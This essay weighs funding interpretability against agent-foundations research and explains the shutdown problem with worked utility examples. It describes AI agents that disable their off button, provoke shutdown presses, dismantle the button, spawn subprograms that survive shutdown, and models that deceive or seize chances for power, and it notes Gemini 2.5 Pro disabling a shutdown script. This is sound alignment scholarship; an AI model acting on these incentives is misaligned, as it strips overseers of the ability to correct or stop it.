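Gao thinks people have given up on full understanding too soon. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. The programmer learns a little from each attempt and may form a misleading picture, whereas a proper debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. A developer who knows why a safety method works can also better predict whether it will still work on a very different future system.

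Gao rejects the idea that ambitious interpretability research lacks good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a feature's real activity with the activity that a written explanation predicts, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them gradually stricter. Gao sees this as an opportunity for progress, though a grantmaker could reasonably take the zeros as evidence that the field is still far from its goal.

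A commenter on Gao's essay questioned whether anyone could fully understand a model, because answering one question about it with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that might change the answer. If Gao would accept a fairly robust answer instead, the commenter did not see why he should call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it might apply to very different AI systems in future.

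Another commenter gave a better reason to keep both kinds of research. When developers select models that pass a particular tool's safety checks, they also favor models that can evade those checks. A deeper understanding might help developers correct the cause of a problem instead of just its symptom. Even an incomplete explanation of a network would be enough for this argument, provided it made developers harder to fool.

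Other researchers thought the field's results were better than its reputation. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote that success stories were becoming more common while many people outside the field remained dismissive. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Goodfire, argues that engineers can build advanced AI that people understand, though Goodfire is an interpretability company with a commercial interest in that view.

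### How the results affect the case for funding

Several years of work toward fully understanding models have produced better tools and much simpler circuits in small models, but nothing close to an explanation of a modern model. The money spent on finding warning signs in real models looks more productive, though some of the best results came from simple methods. The priorities in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals already reflected this.

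The results also weaken the argument that interpretability had better milestones than theory. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and scored its progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of latents. The scores improved, but the team later admitted it didn't know what a lower error meant for its goals. A grantmaker who followed those scores would have seen steady progress while learning little about safety. The 2016 reviewers had a similar difficulty with MIRI's theorems.

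But researchers found the problem with autoencoders fairly quickly, because they could test them against a simpler method on a real model. Nobody has run an equivalent test of logical induction. A funder who backs interpretability may therefore waste money on a bad method, but has a better chance of finding out and changing course. That advantage is real, though smaller than Olah's percentages seemed to imply.

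Interpretability's disappointing results don't show that agent foundations would have done better. A hypothetical funder might have given interpretability a 30% chance of making advanced AI much safer and agent foundations a 5% chance. Disappointing results might lower the first figure to 15% without raising the second. Because the gap would be smaller, other considerations, such as how few people fund agent foundations, would count for more.

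The results are also better evidence of whether the funders were right about the field than of whether their grants helped. Employees of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI did much of the work, including the Sonnet 4.5 audit and the Jacobian lens, so much of it probably didn't depend on grants. University grants may have paid to train people who later contributed, but it is unclear from the published results how much difference that made.

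After these disappointments, the field kept studying neural networks rather than returning to ideal agents. After setting autoencoders aside, the DeepMind team planned to compare models before and after training, study models with deliberately implanted deception, and interpret models that reason at length. It now recommends limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before checking whether it has led to something testable, and it compares basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". Gao is more patient and lists singular learning theory as a promising direction, but that theory is also about neural networks.

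One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* regretted this, and thought that MIRI and Christiano had at least known what it would be like to make progress towards understanding intelligence. The commenter feared that younger researchers would abandon that aim without ever considering it, and argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful and would have done worse if they had pursued only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, and that many people believe these can substantially reduce AI risk without a first-principles theory of intelligence.

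## Problems that critics say interpretability cannot solve

Better tools might have prevented some of the disappointments in interpretability research, but several critics argue that other problems would remain even if the tools worked perfectly. Nobody, they say, has defined what the tools should look for or knows whether the findings would still hold once an AI became more capable. If these critics are right, funders who preferred interpretability to conceptual work left those problems to very few people.

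The critics disagree about what to do instead, so a funder could accept much of their criticism without wanting to pay for agent foundations. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares judged that most research plans avoided the central difficulties, but he endorsed interpretability and thought it was getting about the effort it deserved. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie wanted fewer people in interpretability, mainly so that more could work on governance and on slowing AI development. John Wentworth made the most direct case for theory in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022).

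### The shutdown problem

The shutdown button, a small problem from MIRI's early work, shows what the missing concepts might be. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators when they try to correct it. Such a system lets them alter it or switch it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports the damage. Any system it builds is corrigible too. They studied the button as a miniature version of this general problem and didn't expect anyone to fit one to a real AI.

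In the model, an agent takes one action, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a final action. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which measures how well it expects things to go by its own goals.

Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility for finishing a task and 0 if the programmers switch it off, and there is a 40% chance that they will press the off button. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 units. Disabling the button lowers its utility by one unit but guarantees that it finishes, so it gets 9. The agent therefore disables the button, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive, because it can't finish the task if it is off.

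An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when told. The table shows what happens with different rewards if the agent can also provoke the programmers into pressing the shutdown button.

| Reward for shutting down when told | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Provoke a press | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 | Disables the button |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 5 | Disables the button |
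| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | Gains nothing by interfering |
| 20 | 14 | 9 | 20 | Provokes a press |

The agent disables the button if the reward is below 7.5, and provokes the programmers into pressing it if the reward is above 10. If the agent lost nothing by disabling the button, only a reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives. Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both results. They warned that an agent with too high a reward might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press the button.

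A reward of 10 matches what the agent would get for finishing, so it no longer has an incentive to cause or prevent a button press. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had described this idea in *Utility indifference* (2010), where the AI's supervisor holds a detonator instead of a button.

But an indifferent agent has no reason to look after the button. An agent that expects 10 units of utility whether or not the button works won't repair a loose wire if doing so would lower its total to 9.9. If it can use parts from the button to do its task slightly better and raise the total to 10.1, it will take the button apart. *Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains alignment ideas, therefore adds the requirement that the AI should want to preserve the button, even when it can modify itself.

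The agent might also build a second program to do part of the task. Giving that program a shutdown routine would take effort without increasing the agent's reward, which depends only on whether the agent itself shuts down. When the programmers press the button, the second program keeps running after the agent stops.

Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They didn't expect penalties for bad behaviour to help much, because an agent that gains by misleading its programmers will look for ways to do it that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

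*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. Such an AI would press its own off button if it gained access to it, and if it worked out how to escape human control, it would shut down instead of harming anyone. Goldstein argues that the AI's incentive to manipulate people into switching it off is not so serious. But to get any work out of the AI, people would have to keep the button from it until the work was done, and the incentive would remain until then.

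### What perfect access would settle

Suppose auditors can read everything inside the agent. They can confirm that it expects 10 units whether or not anyone presses the button, detect a plan to take the button apart before the agent acts on it, and see that the second program has no shutdown routine. This would be enough to stop many dangerous systems, and it is far more than anyone can do with a large neural network today.

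The auditors would still have to decide what counts as corrigible. For example, they would have to decide whether an agent halfway through a surgical operation should stop at once or close the wound first. If the agent has persuaded another company's AI to continue its task, they would also have to decide whether that AI should stop too. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers had already specified safe shutdown behaviour, but admitted that this was unrealistic.

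Manipulation is also hard to define. In the model, one kind of manipulative action lowers the agent's utility somewhat and makes the programmers less likely to press the button. But an agent that takes extra care to make the second program corrigible may have the same effects, because the programmers see that care and feel reassured. Soares and colleagues noted that this could be innocent. Auditors with perfect access could see whether the agent acted to reassure the programmers, but they would still have to decide whether that was manipulation, since people also behave well to keep their jobs.

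Developers can often avoid questions about corrigibility in current systems. Google DeepMind stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro from disabling its shutdown script by clarifying an instruction, without any theory of corrigibility. The fix doesn't show that the model would repair a broken shutdown switch or build one into another program, but researchers could test both.

### Knowing which property to look for

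Wentworth's argument for theory starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it. His example is a Soviet factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for quantity, and lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. A powerful enough AI trained to produce results that people rate highly may likewise produce results that only look good.

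He thinks some definitions can withstand this pressure, and calls them "True Names". In his example, engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio. They make sure the leak has zero correlation with the signals, but an eavesdropper finds a more complicated statistical pattern and extracts information anyway.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak is the signal's square. The correlation is zero, because 1 and −1 produce the same leak and cancel out. But an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows that the signal was 0, and one who receives a 1 can rule that out. The right measure is mutual information,

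*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))],

where *X* is the signal and *Y* is the leak. Here it comes to about 0.92 bits, out of 1.58 bits in the signal. If it were zero, no eavesdropper could learn anything from the leak, however clever. Engineers would still have to think of every channel, though, since the device might also leak through its power supply.

Wentworth wants equally robust definitions of goals and of optimizers, meaning systems that search for ways to achieve a goal. He argues that researchers could use these definitions to inspect a trained network for a goal its developers never intended. This makes theory less of a rival to interpretability, because it could help interpretability researchers know what to look for.

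Segerie argued that researchers who find a feature that responds to guns still don't know whether the system is dangerous or just good at recognizing dangerous objects. He called the question of whether a single feature is dangerous "mis-specified", because danger comes from abilities that combine many features, such as hacking or flattering users. He also thought researchers had learned more about deception by reasoning about the concept than by looking inside networks.

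The best reply is that researchers can partly detect something without fully defining it. Anthropic's auditors reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested without a theory of what a test is. Researchers can also improve a rough concept by seeing where it fails. Doctors treated infections before they could define every disease, and they improved their definitions as they studied patients.

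A comment on *Why Agent Foundations?* disputes that approximations are the problem. Suppose an AI maximizes an approximate measure of utility that is never more than 1 unit from the true value, and the plan it chooses scores 90. That plan is truly worth at least 89. The best possible plan can't be worth more than 91, because it would then have scored above 90 and the AI would have chosen it. So the AI loses at most 2 units. Goodhart's law causes disasters only if the approximation is very wrong in some situations, usually unfamiliar ones.

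The commenter concluded that approximations are fine if they generalize well. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether a detector works on new kinds of input. But an AI that searches hard for plans will tend to find cases where the approximation fails, and a test on a few thousand examples may include none of them.

Theory has a matching weakness. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers can't reliably implement their intended goal in an AI system, however well they specify it. If so, even a perfect definition of corrigibility would not be enough to produce a corrigible network, and someone would have to look inside the network to find out whether training had worked.

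### Goals that change as a system becomes more capable

Soares's main worry in 2022 was the "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't. He compared this to human evolution, which selected people for having children until they became capable enough to invent birth control. Most of humanity's later abilities came from culture and textbooks rather than genetic changes. An AI might likewise gain many of its abilities by learning and reasoning after its developers had finished correcting its goals. In a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that learning how to aim such a system at anything seemed harder to him than choosing where to aim it.

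Demski and Garrabrant describe another way unwanted goals can appear. An agent that wants to save the world may need money, and may create a subsystem that cares only about making money. The subsystem could suggest plans that make money and ruin the world. An agent might also create such a subsystem by accident, if it searches through possible solutions and some of those solutions are themselves agents.

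An audit could therefore be accurate but soon out of date. There may also be no deceptive thoughts for it to find. Segerie quotes Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who argues that a model need not be thinking about deception to be deceptive. A factory's cleaning robot has no plan for what it would do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but it could still take the chance if one came.

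Soares thought interpretability would solve the problem only if three things were true. The tools would have to keep working on difficult concepts after the sharp left turn, the AI's design would have to make it easy to aim at a goal people chose, and researchers would have to understand that design well enough to aim it. He doubted all three. He expected interpretability mainly to make some other plan more effective, but still thought it was well worth doing.

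Interpretability researchers can reply that only they can find out whether goals change in this way. They can compare a model's internal activity before and after further training, or while it learns during use, and theorists have no other source of such data. Nobody has shown that a sharp left turn will happen, and if abilities grow gradually, auditors can repeat their checks at each stage.

So far, more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures. This wouldn't persuade Soares, who wrote that his view did not predict much more warning than people already had. His position is consistent, and the turn he predicts could come without warning. But a funder who accepts his view can't expect the next few years of experiments to show whether he is right, and has to rely on analogies like the one with evolution.

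Theory hasn't solved this problem either. As a test case, Soares proposed an AI that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple concept, and the AI wouldn't have to be corrigible, yet he thought people had basically no idea how to build an AI that would keep this goal as its abilities grew.

### Concepts that don't match ours

Even if an AI keeps its goals, people may lose the ability to read them. Soares illustrated this with imaginary researchers who scan animals' brains throughout evolution. They decode the visual system and follow its development into primates, but once the primates invent language and abstract mathematics, the researchers' tools are of little use for following thoughts about topology.

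One critic objected to a plan to train a second system, alongside an AI, to report what the AI knows. If the AI becomes more capable than the second system, he argued, the reports become unreliable. If the second system keeps up, it is itself a very capable AI, and people need a reason to trust it. The same dilemma applies to using AI to automate interpretability.

A related problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call an ontological crisis, happens when an agent discovers that its goal refers to things that aren't in its best account of the world. Diamond consists of carbon atoms bonded in a particular pattern, so an AI that aims to make diamond and then adopts a physics without atoms has to decide what in the new theory counts as diamond. An auditor who had labelled the AI's old "carbon atom" feature would have the same difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a successor could respect the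 goals of something "stupid, manipulable, and not even using the right ontology", which is how people might look to a much smarter AI.

How closely a network's concepts resemble ours is largely an empirical question. Wentworth suspects that many concepts are natural, meaning that very different minds will discover them because of how the world is organized. Soares doubted this but praised the idea for addressing the real problem. Language models learn from human writing, so there is some reason to expect them to share human concepts. Using the Jacobian lens, researchers found recognizable words in some of Sonnet 4.5's activity, though not in all of it. They can find out whether the readable part is shrinking by repeating such measurements on increasingly capable models.

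Theorists also need measurements of a network's activity. A theorem about goals applies to a network only if someone can identify which parts of that activity are the goals, and purely mathematical work can't do this for a particular network.

### Searching where progress is visible

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), Wentworth compares alignment researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. To explain this behavior, he first describes two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is making no progress, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same amount of time on an easier problem and gets results. He continues, and funders keep paying him because they can see that he is making progress but can't easily measure whether it matters.

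Suppose 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones. After a year, 10 of the first group and 80 of the second have results, and funders renew only those 90 grants. Nearly 90% of the researchers who still have funding now work on easy problems, although nobody decided that those problems were more important.

Segerie saw signs that newcomers were similarly drawn to interpretability. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, were on interpretability. One organization's interpretability hackathons attracted about three times as many participants as its other events. These figures reflect newcomers' interests and don't explain why funders supported the field, but they fit Olah's promise in the 2021 call that a new circuit would reliably give a researcher something to report.

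Interpretability researchers may face the same pressure within their field. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the recent practice of judging interpretability against methods that require fewer resources and ignore a model's internals. It argues that this practice selects for work that beats those methods rather than work that produces understanding.

Wentworth admits that the easy problems could be the right ones. His story about Alice and Bob explains how a field could neglect important problems, but it doesn't show that this field has. In a later review of the essay, one reader replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritizing problems by how tractable they are. Another reader found parts of the essay insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without confronting the hardest problem directly.

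The record of theoretical research supports the first reader. MIRI defended basic research in 2017 with examples from the history of science, but its own agenda has produced few specifications that an engineer could use. The 2015 paper left the shutdown problem open, and philosophers were still proposing new approaches to it in 2024. Soares himself estimated that, at the pace of the previous decade, the kind of research MIRI supported would take a century to produce an understanding of minds good enough to align them.

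He added that only three to six people were doing this work, and that with fifty, one of them might find a way to make progress. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, work that takes five people 100 years would take fifty people ten. Research rarely scales that neatly, and suitable people are hard to find. Still, progress was slow partly because there were so few theorists, so a funder can't use the slow pace as independent proof that more theorists would achieve nothing.

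*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment will probably progress the same way. This is good evidence about how researchers make networks more capable, but less certain evidence about alignment, because a failed attempt at alignment could do more harm than a failed attempt at a better chatbot, which usually wastes only time and money.

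Defenders of interpretability have also used arguments that apply equally to agent foundations. In a comment on Segerie's post, Richard Ngo objected that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* points out that Segerie's case requires interpretability to have little use in the vast majority of plausible futures, so a defender needs to describe only some futures where it helps. A funder who accepts these arguments for interpretability needs another reason to reject theory, such as its cost or slow progress.

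Progress in agent foundations is hard to judge because theorists and outsiders disagree about what it should look like. The essay *Agent foundations* describes the field as not really mathematics and not really science. Mathematicians can prove theorems that describe nothing real, and scientists test theories by predicting observations. If neither standard fits, a funder may have to trust the theorists' own judgment, which Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do in 2016.

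### How many attempts humanity will get

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Interpretability researchers can test whether their detectors work in unfamiliar situations, whether more capable models become harder to interpret, and whether goals change as a system continues to learn. Theorists could support their case by, for example, defining corrigibility and showing that the definition predicts which trained systems will preserve their own off switches.

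Evidence from today's systems is much less useful for deciding how many mistakes with a very powerful AI people could recover from. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody could try again after a failure. He writes that ordinary human science could solve the problem with 100 years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky fears that people will align the first dangerous AI with methods as poor as the sigmoid, a curve that most neural networks passed signals through for decades. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4. Training sends corrections backwards through the layers and multiplies them by this slope at each one, so after ten layers the sigmoids alone have shrunk a correction to a millionth of its size or less. The rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones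 with zero, avoids this because its slope is 1 for positive inputs. It is also simpler, but researchers took decades to find and adopt it.

What a funder should support can depend on how many attempts people get at aligning a powerful AI. Suppose each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, and theoretical research would raise this to 35%. With one attempt, the research adds 5 percentage points. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97% without the research, which adds only about 1.5 points. If people can recover from failures, a funder may do better to fund tools that help people learn from each failure.

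Expecting only one attempt at aligning AI doesn't automatically favour agent foundations, because an interpretability tool that caught a badly aligned AI before anyone released it would also raise the chance of success on the first attempt. In favour of theory, Wentworth argues that people can get things right by luck, but may not know whether they have without a robust definition. Some encryption was secure before anyone could prove it, but people also made many disastrous mistakes before they had a good theory of encryption.

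Critics and defenders also disagree about how much people can learn from weaker systems. Soares and colleagues observed that a simple program is easy to shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins when an agent can consider disabling the button or manipulating its programmers. Some current models can consider disabling the button, so developers now have real failures to study. If more powerful systems fail in similar ways, people will have had a lot of practice before the critical attempt. But if greater ability changes how systems fail, as Soares expects, people will learn little about that attempt from their success with weaker systems.

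The case for funding theory also depends on how much time is left. Soares and Yudkowsky expected few second chances, but by 2024 they had given up on finishing the theory in time. A funder who agrees with them about the danger but expects more time has a stronger reason to fund theory than they had.
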